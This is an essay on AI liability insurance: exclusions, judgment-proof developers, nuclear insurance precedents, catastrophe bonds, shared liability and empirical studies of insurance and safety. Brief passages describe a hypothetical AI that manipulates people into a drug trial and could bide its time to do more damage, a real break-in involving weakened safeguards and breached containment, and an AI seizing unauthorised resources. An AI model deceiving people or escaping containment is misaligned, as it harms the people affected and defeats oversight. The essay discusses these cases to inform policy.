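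An exclusion gives all three a stronger incentive to be careful than a flat premium does. Silent cover is close to a flat premium, because the insurer has not priced AI risk. So where insurers replace silent cover with exclusions, the affected companies should become somewhat more careful, at least if they notice the change.

A premium that responds quickly to safety work does as well as an exclusion for the first group of managers and better for the other two. The optimists in the last row would still skip the test, but they would run it if the policy paid more than $150 million of the loss, because the discount would then reflect the insurer's estimate of most of the risk. Limits of $25 million to $50 million are too low to have this effect.

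The incentive can also fall on the wrong company, because most of the new exclusions apply to businesses that use AI. A retailer without cover may supervise its AI agents more closely or refuse to use them, but it cannot fix the model and has limited power to make the developer do so. An exclusion also does little to help third parties who are harmed if the company responsible cannot pay them.

Because the standard exclusions are optional, an insurer could attach one to every policy and remove it for companies that pass an inspection, which would make passing a condition of cover. The filings don't require this, and an insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones will find it simpler to exclude them all.

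Sacks has suggested a version aimed at executives, according to the Hindustan Times. Directors-and-officers insurance protects executives from personal liability, but an insurer might deny that cover in some cases after someone had reported a safety issue internally under a voluntary industry agreement. This would put pressure on the people who decide whether to delay a release. It could also lead them to discourage such reports, unless insurers denied cover to executives who ignored a problem and protected those who recorded it and acted on it.

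## Losses too large for a developer or an insurer to pay

The earlier calculations mostly assumed that a developer could pay for the $200 million accident. The calculations are different for much larger accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Insurers have the same limit, so neither the developer nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm beyond what the two can pay together.

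### How limited assets weaken the incentive

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a 1 percent chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. A precaution costing 4 would halve that chance. It is worth taking because it would prevent 5 of expected harm (0.5 percent of 1,000). But the firm can lose only its 100, so the precaution would save it just 0.5, and it would not take it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that firms unable to pay in full for the harm they cause also take on too many risky activities. The firm in this example would start a business that earned 3 a year and caused 10 of expected harm, because it would expect to pay only 1 of the 10.

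The firm also has little reason to buy insurance, because full cover at a fair price would cost it 10 a year, and 9 of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave with the victims. So the law may have to require the cover. The table shows how much the precaution would then save the firm.

| Arrangement | Saving from the precaution | Does the firm spend the 4? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.5 | No |
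| Compulsory full cover, risk-based premium | 5 | Yes |
| Compulsory full cover, flat premium | 0 | No |
| Compulsory cover with a limit of 200, risk-based premium | 1.5 | No |
| Compulsory cover with a limit of 800, risk-based premium | 4.5 | Yes |

With an insurance limit of 200, the precaution cuts the premium from 2 to 1 and reduces the firm's own expected loss by 0.5. Neither the firm nor the insurer would pay the remaining 700 of harm, so it doesn't affect the premium or the firm's decision. The firm takes the precaution only if the limit exceeds 700.

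Full cover at a flat premium is worse for safety than no insurance. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how often the utility inspects the plant or how well it trains its staff, the utility may cut back on both. Without the policy, it might have paid for inspections and training to protect its own $200 million.

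A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a firm that takes enough care is not liable. A firm with assets of 500 would save only 2.5 by taking the precaution under strict liability, but 5 under negligence if courts treated the precaution as reasonable care.

The law could also bar firms from the activity unless they own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe care, but that asset requirements may be better when they cannot. An asset requirement does not weaken anyone's incentives, but it excludes the firm with 100, which could have paid a fair premium and operated safely. In this model, firms that must insure buy only the legal minimum, so that minimum largely determines how much care they take.

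The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that limited assets can also make care cheaper for a firm. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway. In the example, the chance of an accident after the precaution is 0.5 percent, so this lowers the precaution's expected cost to the firm from 4 to 3.98. If the chance were still 50 percent, the cost would fall to 2. The effect therefore hardly matters for rare disasters. Trout adds that studies of environmental harm, including one of Texas oil drillers, find strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care.

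### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

Trout doubts that this is the main problem with the biggest AI developers. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, so what matters is whether a developer could pay that much itself. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, since they owned little besides software and depended on staff who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay only if investors kept funding them after a disaster.

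This result surprised Trout, who had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion. Trout now thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition, but it fits the view that the race for market share and overconfidence matter more than judgment-proofness.

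The doubt applies only to losses in the tens of billions of dollars. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most about 3 percent of $16 trillion.

### Why insurers run out of capacity

An insurer holds much less capital than the total cover it sells, because it does not expect all its customers to claim at once. This works only if their losses are mostly unrelated.

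Suppose one insurer covers the first section's hundred companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost never receive more than five in a year, so $50 million is enough to pay them. But if all hundred companies use the same AI model, and a single fault in it would harm them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Expected claims are $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs 20 times as much capital in the second. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, its annual cost rises from $2.5 million to $50 million. Customers would have to pay for that in their premiums, and none of them could reduce it much by being careful, although the developer of the shared model could.

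All US property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, according to Trout, and it has to support every other risk they cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Trout expects that nobody would sell a developer more than about $500 million of catastrophe cover. At 10 percent, full cover would cost the firm in the example 100 a year, which is everything it owns.

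Insurers usually exclude such risks, sometimes only after a disaster. After the September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, terrorism cover became so scarce that large construction projects stalled, because banks often require it before they lend, and the government had to intervene. Trout warns that silent cover could lead to the same result with AI.

An insurer can also be too willing to sell cover, because it can't lose more than its capital. If an insurer with capital of 300 covers the whole of a 1,000 loss that has a 1% chance of happening, it breaks even on a premium of 3, although the expected loss is 10. Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

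Developers and insurers may also expect the government to rescue them, which economists call charity hazard. If the firm in the example expects help that would let it keep 60 of its 100, the precaution saves it only 0.2. The help could come as cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services instead of a bailout. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible seem to have received little charity in the end, but they relied on the government's emergency response. Trout thinks rescues are becoming more likely for AI developers as officials come to see them as vital to the economy and national security. But a disaster could also turn the public against the industry, so developers can't count on a rescue.

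### Why a captive provides little discipline

If the law required developers to insure, the largest would probably use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. A captive lets its parent avoid a commercial insurer's markup and can write a policy to fit the parent's needs.

But a captive adds very little pressure to be careful. Suppose the firm in the example moves 50 of its 100 into a captive. Victims can collect no more than 100 from the group, so the precaution still saves the group only 0.5. No outsider has put up any money, and the people who would inspect the firm work for it. The captive has no other customers, so it has less reason to keep a strong credit rating. It might buy reinsurance from an outside company that insisted on its own checks, but this would help only if the reinsurer took a large share of the risk.

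### What nuclear insurance achieved

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring an industry against rare disasters. US utilities at first largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to carry insurance, settled who would be liable, capped that liability, and provided government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on part of the required cover.

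In 1975 Congress added a second layer, called retrospective assessments. If an accident at any plant costs more than ANI's policy pays, every operator in the country has to contribute. The government also charged operators a fee for its own backing. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. The fee gave utilities a reason to build smaller plants, but not to run them more carefully.

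ANI's premiums, by contrast, depend partly on its engineers' inspections. The engineers' ratings correlate with the reports of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. The ratings therefore seem to reflect real differences in safety, although the engineers may partly be repeating what the regulator has already found.

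Insurers also estimated the overall risk better than the government, according to a 1992 study of the nuclear industry's accident record. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate means an accident about every four years, and the report's means one about every 200 years.

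Even so, ANI's cover did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. There might have been more such accidents without ANI, but nobody can say how many. Under the retrospective assessments, each operator already stood to pay for the others' accidents, but Trout notes that operators began to police each other only after they had been through a disaster and begun paying premiums in advance. Present bias would explain the delay, but the shock of the accident would explain it equally well.

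After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damning information to the regulator.

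Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, while each plant produces more electricity. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but their effect is hard to separate from the others because INPO, the mutual and stricter federal regulation all arrived at around the same time. The regulator can also close a plant, which is a stronger threat than any premium, and according to research Trout cites, INPO works only because operators fear stricter rules. The record is therefore better evidence that insurers can assess a plant's safety than that they improved it.

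The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. NEIL mainly covers operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant, so its members had a direct interest in prevention. A developer may lack that interest when the victims are strangers. Most utilities also had local monopolies and lost little by sharing safety lessons, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that regulators knew how to make reactors safe, while nobody yet knows how to make AI systems much more powerful than today's safe. Weil also argues that Price-Anderson's liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

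### Compulsory cover through a mutual

Trout proposes to require insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer's policy would have to cover about $2 billion or more and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, harm from biological or chemical weapons, or failures caused by large numbers of AI agents. Developers could not use captive insurers to meet the requirement. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make insurers cover them through a joint pool like ANI, at higher prices, if the developers did not form one.

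A broader law could easily do less for safety. If many companies had to carry $100 million policies against all kinds of AI harm, insurers would give each company little attention and learn about the risks only as claims came in. If they stood to lose $2 billion on each of a few developers, they would have to study the risks beforehand. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, and pay for safety research that helps all of them. Even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

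The main weakness is that $2 billion is small compared with the catastrophes Trout has in mind. It would cover the $200 million accident, but if the harm is many times the limit, the developer is in the same position as the firm with a limit of 200, which declined the precaution. The mutual would also need four years to collect enough for a single $2 billion claim if five developers each paid in $100 million a year. The developers would also be asking rivals to inspect their most valuable secrets.

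Trout and Weil disagree about what should happen if a developer can't get cover. Trout says that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory, so wants a guaranteed supplier of cover. Weil thinks that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. Weil is right if the premium reflects the danger. But if the premium is high mainly because insurers lack capital or know little about AI, it could stop a careful developer as easily as a careless one.

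### Insurers instead of verifiers that developers pay

Several recent laws and bills would rely on private verifiers to check developers' safety. The government sets the goals and licenses independent organisations, which compete to certify developers. As introduced in July 2026, the federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed.

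Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, so a strict verifier would lose business to a lenient one. The state could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need expertise to identify them, and it would be using verifiers because it lacks that expertise. Weil would require liability insurance instead. An insurer could hire the same experts, or the same verification firm, but it would lose money if they were wrong.

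Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay its fees. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned and needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests now because their own customers want products that won't hurt them, but the victims of an AI system that attacks other companies may not be its developer's customers.

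An insurer could base the premium on a model's computing power, test results and range of uses, and charge more when these are hard to assess. Developers would then have a reason to make their systems easier to inspect. The insurer would make a new assessment after a major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

But developers would choose their insurers too, and for rare disasters an insurer can be lenient for a long time before it has to pay a claim. If the chance of a claim is 1 percent a year, an insurer that charges half the proper price will probably profit for decades. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the most extreme risks. Weil also says the government would need no AI expertise, since it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers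 were solvent. That seems too optimistic, because Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators setting insurance requirements must estimate the most harm a system is likely to cause, which is one of the hardest questions about it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more capital than insurers, and catastrophe bonds can use some of it to cover large losses. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would go toward the damages. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get it back.

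The strongest argument for these bonds is that the money is set aside before the accident, so nobody can fail to pay it. The developer's payments could also depend on an independent index of its safety practices. Investors in risks this uncertain want to be paid several times their expected loss. The proposal assumes that they would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want 10 to 14 percent in return. If the price stayed at five times the expected loss, a bond of 900 would cost the firm in the first example 45 a year, and the precaution would halve that, saving 22.5 for a cost of 4. This is a very strong incentive, but the firm gets it only if the index reflects the precaution.

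The bonds would be small at first. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which, according to the proposal, could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. By comparison, the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017 cost about $10 billion. Investors might also dislike the timing of the losses, since a catastrophe that triggered the bonds, unlike a hurricane, would probably lower AI companies' share prices too. According to the proposal, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

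The event that releases the money is also hard to define. If investors wait for a court judgment, victims may go unpaid for years. An automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but a disaster might happen without setting it off. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry reach a set total. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

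### Shared residual liability

Friedman proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares. The proposal is modeled on the state funds through which US insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

Suppose there are ten firms like the one in the first example, each with assets of 100. If one causes harm of 1,000, it pays 100 and the other nine pay 900 between them. A firm that takes the precaution still saves itself only 0.5, but it also saves each of the others 0.5. If all ten took it, each would spend 4 and save 5. Friedman expects this shared liability to lead developers to monitor each other, agree on safety standards, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

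Each firm would still gain by skipping its own precaution, because doing so would save it 4 and cost it only 0.5. The plan therefore depends on the firms catching and punishing those that cheat. Nuclear operators had much the same liability after 1975 but did not organise until after Three Mile Island. An accident costing 1,000 would also bankrupt all ten firms, and a real AI disaster could shrink every developer's assets just when payment was due.

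Friedman's main concern is moral hazard. The simplest protection is to make other developers pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. But that could destroy a company whose staff were needed to contain the damage, or send those staff to a less careful rival. Friedman suggests that the industry could instead lend the developer the money.

Trout and colleagues would combine this with other remedies. A mutual would provide part of the cover, catastrophe bonds would bring in outside capital, and the rest of the industry would pay any liability that still bankrupted a developer.

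### A government insurer

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government insure developers against losses too large for any private fund. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee based on the risk. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already commits the government to share very large terrorism losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. The strongest argument for charging developers is that the government would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway, and it now provides that protection for free. A fee would also work for disasters so severe that no court could collect damages afterwards.

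The government would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, which encourages honesty if most other respondents are honest too. The government would leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee, so the developer would have no reason to understate the risk. Rivals could still gain by exaggerating it, so Trout wants most respondents to be independent.

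Some of the money would go to safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. In its standard form, if five developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $25 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $5 million. Unlike the other remedies, matching directly addresses developers' underfunding of research their rivals can use.

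The main objection is that experts may not know the risk. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25 percent or more. A fee based on 25 percent would be five times as high as one based on 5 percent. The fee could also repeat the nuclear fee's mistake. In Trout's sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless they also judged each developer's safeguards, a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model.

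### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims would receive compensation, and the developer would also pay punitive damages for having released a system that deceives people, since a more cunning one might have waited for a chance to do much more damage.

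Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as the disaster in the first example, so the firm has a 10 percent chance of one each year. If each near miss costs the firm 100 in damages and the precaution halves their frequency, the precaution saves it an average of 5 a year. This is as strong an incentive as full insurance would give, and nobody has to raise 1,000. If near misses were only twice as common as the disaster, the precaution would save the firm just 1 a year, because a court cannot take more than the firm owns. Weil acknowledges this limit. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the method could deal with harm up to 1,000 times what anyone could insure, but if there were only ten, it probably could not deal with the worst risks.

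Trout raises four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might be unconstitutional. It may be hard to tell which small harms point to larger risks. Courts' estimates of those risks would vary widely. The signal to developers would be so unclear that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. The third objection seems the most serious, because an insurer could not price awards that varied a hundredfold from one jury to the next, and without a premium the developer would have no advance warning.

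The July break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind. The damage was limited, but Weil says the failures behind the break-in, weakened safeguards and breached containment, are the same ones that would lead to the worst disasters. Punishing near misses works best for systems that fail often and visibly, because a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would give the courts no near misses to punish.

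## Evidence from industries that tied insurance to safety

People on both sides of the debate over regulation by insurance, including Trout, have relied mostly on examples. A few economists have instead measured what happened to accidents when an industry's insurance changed.

Recorded accidents can fall because firms take more precautions, because risky firms leave the industry, or because more accidents go unrecorded. Suppose ten careful firms have one accident a year each and ten careless firms have three each, for a total of 40. If the careless firms become careful, the total falls to 20. If they close and nobody takes over their business, it falls to 10. If they carry on as before but hide two out of every three accidents, the recorded total also falls to 20. So for each industry, it matters which of these changes happened.

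### Requiring cover from firms that could not pay

A small oil company can drill a well, take the profits and go bankrupt before it has to seal the well or clean up a spill. A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas firms buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on a firm's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The cover was a bond, under which the insurer pays if the firm doesn't clean up but can normally reclaim the money from the firm. A bond therefore creates less moral hazard than liability insurance.

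In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of the bond requirement. The rule applied to each firm from its annual licence renewal, which fell between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare similar firms that did and did not yet need a bond. Most of the firms were very small. Four fifths had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000 (*Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*).

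Many small firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect. Among firms that had been producing before 1997, 14.9 percent left that year, compared with 9.2 percent the year before and 5.5 percent the year after. The share that left was 28.3 percent in the smallest fifth of firms and 7.1 percent in the largest fifth, where it was almost the same as the year before.

Their wells often stayed in use under new operators. Among the smallest 60 percent of firms, 15.6 percent of drilling leases changed hands that year, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The smallest 80 percent of firms also cut their output by about 5 percent once they needed a bond.

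The environmental record also improved. Firms leaving the industry had together abandoned about 16 wells a month before the change, and abandoned about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, with the decline among small drillers. The rate of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when neighbouring Louisiana is used as a comparison.

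So risky firms left, and those that remained seem to have taken more care, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. The estimates for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed in June 2001, which was nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have prepared early, or something else may have changed. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced at the time and found them mostly procedural. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the 69 percent drop in blowouts could reflect better drilling, the departure of bad drillers, or both.

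Firms can also move a liability to a company that is less able to pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that US oil and gas firms often transfer low-earning wells, and that these wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. An AI developer could similarly run its riskiest work through a subsidiary with few assets. An insurance requirement would prevent this only if it applied to whichever company ran the model.

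### Replacing a flat fee with risk-based premiums

Michigan gas stations already had cover for fuel leaks, but the way they paid for it changed. Federal rules from the late 1980s required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that paid for cleanups and charged every owner the same small fee, whatever the condition of the tank. Such fees were typically $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

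*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Private insurers' premiums depended heavily on equipment. One major insurer's base price in 2004 was $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, so an owner could save about $5,000 a year by replacing three of the oldest tanks. A past leak added only 10 to 20 percent to the premium.

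| Leaks per 100 sites a year | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all sites | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois, all sites | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Michigan, sites open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | 4.57 |
| Illinois, sites open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | 2.55 |

Across all sites, the extra fall in Michigan was about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of its earlier rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

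About half of the extra improvement came from sites that stayed open, which retired more of their old tanks than similar sites in Illinois did. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. Risk-based premiums therefore appear to have improved prevention and led risky sites to close.

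The main weakness is that Michigan had more room to improve. Sites that stayed open there had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so a 1998 federal deadline for protecting old tanks against corrosion might have reduced leaks more in Michigan anyway. Owners could also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because failing to report a leak carries a penalty of $11,000 a day and owners have to test the site when they remove a tank, though they have no firm figures on unreported leaks.

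The study compares flat-price insurance with risk-priced insurance, so it does not show that owners with private insurance took more care than they would have with none. The result therefore fits Abraham and Schwarcz's view that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance created. Going without cover might still have been worse, because a small firm can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*.

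The state funds could also refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but they usually paid anyway. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, explained that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." A government insurer for AI catastrophes would probably face the same pressure to pay, because refusing a claim could leave the victims uncompensated.

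### Pricing by past claims

An insurer can learn a lot about a fuel tank's risk from its age and wall construction, but workers' compensation insurers rely more on an employer's past claims. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own claims, while a small employer's hardly does, because a few workers produce too few claims to be a reliable guide to risk. Researchers have used this difference to study whether tying premiums to claims affects safety.

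Studies of experience rating in workers' compensation have reached conflicting results. James Chelius and Robert Smith's *Experience-Rating and Injury Prevention* (1983) compared large and small employers across US states and found no sign that experience rating made the large ones safer. John Ruser's *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985) used data on US manufacturing and found that recorded injuries rose when states paid injured workers more generous benefits, but rose less in industries with larger employers. Ruser argued that higher benefits make each injury more expensive for an experience-rated employer, which then tries harder to prevent injuries. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

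Ruser's pattern could also arise if large employers became better at contesting claims. In a 2002 study of firms in Quebec, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that experience rating led employers to put more effort into both safety and claims management. Douglas Hyatt and Boris Kralj found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely to appeal against decisions in workers' favour. Some of those appeals may have been justified, but winning an appeal doesn't make a workplace safer.

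In 1989, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that the rate of fatal accidents at work in the United States would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are much harder to hide than sprained backs, so this is good evidence that the system does more than change what gets recorded. But the estimate covers the whole system and relies on comparisons between places with different benefits, so it does not isolate the effect of experience rating.

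These studies suggest that experience rating prevents some injuries and suppresses some claims, but nobody has measured well how much it does of each. An insurer that used experience rating for an AI developer's frequent small losses, such as copyright complaints, would need to check whether claims fell because the developer made fewer errors or because it hired more lawyers to contest claims.

### Monitoring drivers and discounting flood protection

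An insurer that monitors how its customers behave can adjust their premiums without waiting for claims. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US car insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into their cars for up to six months. It recorded habits such as speeding, hard braking and driving at night. Volunteers got an initial discount averaging 4.6 percent. At renewal, the insurer adjusted their premiums based on how they had driven, which gave them another 7 percent off on average. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

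Jin and Vasserman followed the volunteers after monitoring ended to separate its effect on their driving from the tendency of safer drivers to volunteer. They compared the change in the volunteers' claims with the change among drivers who never had the device. Volunteers made about 23 percent fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. Most had the device for only part of that period, and adjusting for this gives the 30 percent improvement that Trout cites.

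Drivers who volunteered for monitoring drove more safely while they were monitored, and this change explains 64 percent of the difference in claims between them and other drivers during that period. The other 36 percent arose because the volunteers were already safer drivers. An insurer that simply compared the two groups would have overstated the effect of monitoring on driving by more than half.

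The average driver might respond less than the volunteers did. Only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the monitoring, and people who found it easy to improve may have been more willing to sign up. Claims also rose again once the device was gone, which supports monitoring an AI developer throughout the policy instead of assessing it only at the start.

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) studied sensor data on another group of drivers and also found that they drove more safely after joining such a scheme. Jin and Vasserman note that these drivers did not drive less. Monitoring an AI developer might likewise lead it to run its agents more carefully without running fewer of them.

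NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) estimates the programme's overall gain at about $13 per driver a year, two thirds of it from safer driving. The insurer kept its data to itself. Jin and Vasserman calculate that if the law had forced it to share the data with its rivals, it would have offered smaller incentives and fewer drivers would have joined. The proposal by Trout and colleagues to pool data on AI incidents could have the same drawback if it also covered the results of costly monitoring.

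The car insurer did not assign drivers to the programme at random. *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with 357 people, mainly students, that randomly varied whether participants had insurance and whether they got a premium discount for precautions. Each participant owned a virtual house and could spend play money, later converted into euros, on protecting it from floods over 12 rounds. The table shows average spending on protection in the first round, with a 15 percent deductible for those who had insurance.

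| Chance of a flood per round | No insurance | Insurance without a discount | Insurance with a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 7,288 | 4,050 | 8,417 |
| 3 percent | 2,712 | 2,405 | 3,283 |

When floods were likely, participants with insurance but no discount spent much less on protection than those without insurance, which is moral hazard. The discount more than offset this drop. When floods were rare, insurance made little difference to spending unless the deductible was very small, but the discount still increased spending. In theory, a discount that only returns the insurer's saving can at most restore an uninsured person's incentive to invest in protection. It may have done more here because the discount was certain, while the flood might never come.

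*Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports a related experiment with 2,111 Dutch homeowners in floodplains. A discount again raised spending on protection, whether the insurance was compulsory or voluntary. The researchers found no moral hazard, and many cautious people bought both insurance and protection.

Because researchers assigned the discounts at random, selection cannot explain these results. But the houses were virtual, and the insurer automatically knew about every precaution and exactly how much damage each would prevent. The experiments therefore show how people respond to accurate discounts, which AI insurers do not yet offer.

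### Cover without supervision

Insurers that protect company directors and officers from shareholder lawsuits have customers more like AI developers. These insurers could watch how a company is run and charge more for bad governance. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across this market. They found that insurers did not monitor customers' governance while a policy was in force or control the cost of defending lawsuits.

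Baker and Griffith's companion article, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, is less negative about pricing. Underwriters told Baker and Griffith that they did try to charge riskier companies more and paid particular attention to a company's "culture" and "character". Such judgments are difficult to turn into price differences large enough to change anyone's behaviour.

Baker and Griffith think the most likely reason for the lack of monitoring is that the managers who choose the insurance do not much want an outsider to supervise them.

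Baker and Griffith's interviews show what insurers do, but without a comparison group of similar uninsured companies, they cannot show whether insurance led to more misconduct. They do show that a large insurance market can operate for decades even when insurers supervise their customers very little.

They recommended that companies disclose what they pay for this insurance, so that investors could use the price as a signal of risk. The same idea could apply to publicly listed AI developers. If two developers of similar size had to publish their liability premiums and one paid twice as much for the same cover, investors would have a reason to ask why.

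Compulsory car insurance provides a more direct warning, because researchers have measured the harm. In their 2004 study *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used the compulsory insurance laws that many US states introduced between 1970 and 1998 to estimate how insuring more drivers affects traffic deaths. They found that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. On that estimate, a law that cut the share from 15 to 10 percent would raise deaths by about 10 percent.

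They also found more deaths in states that had adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. Both results suggest that people drive less carefully when they expect to pay less for an accident.

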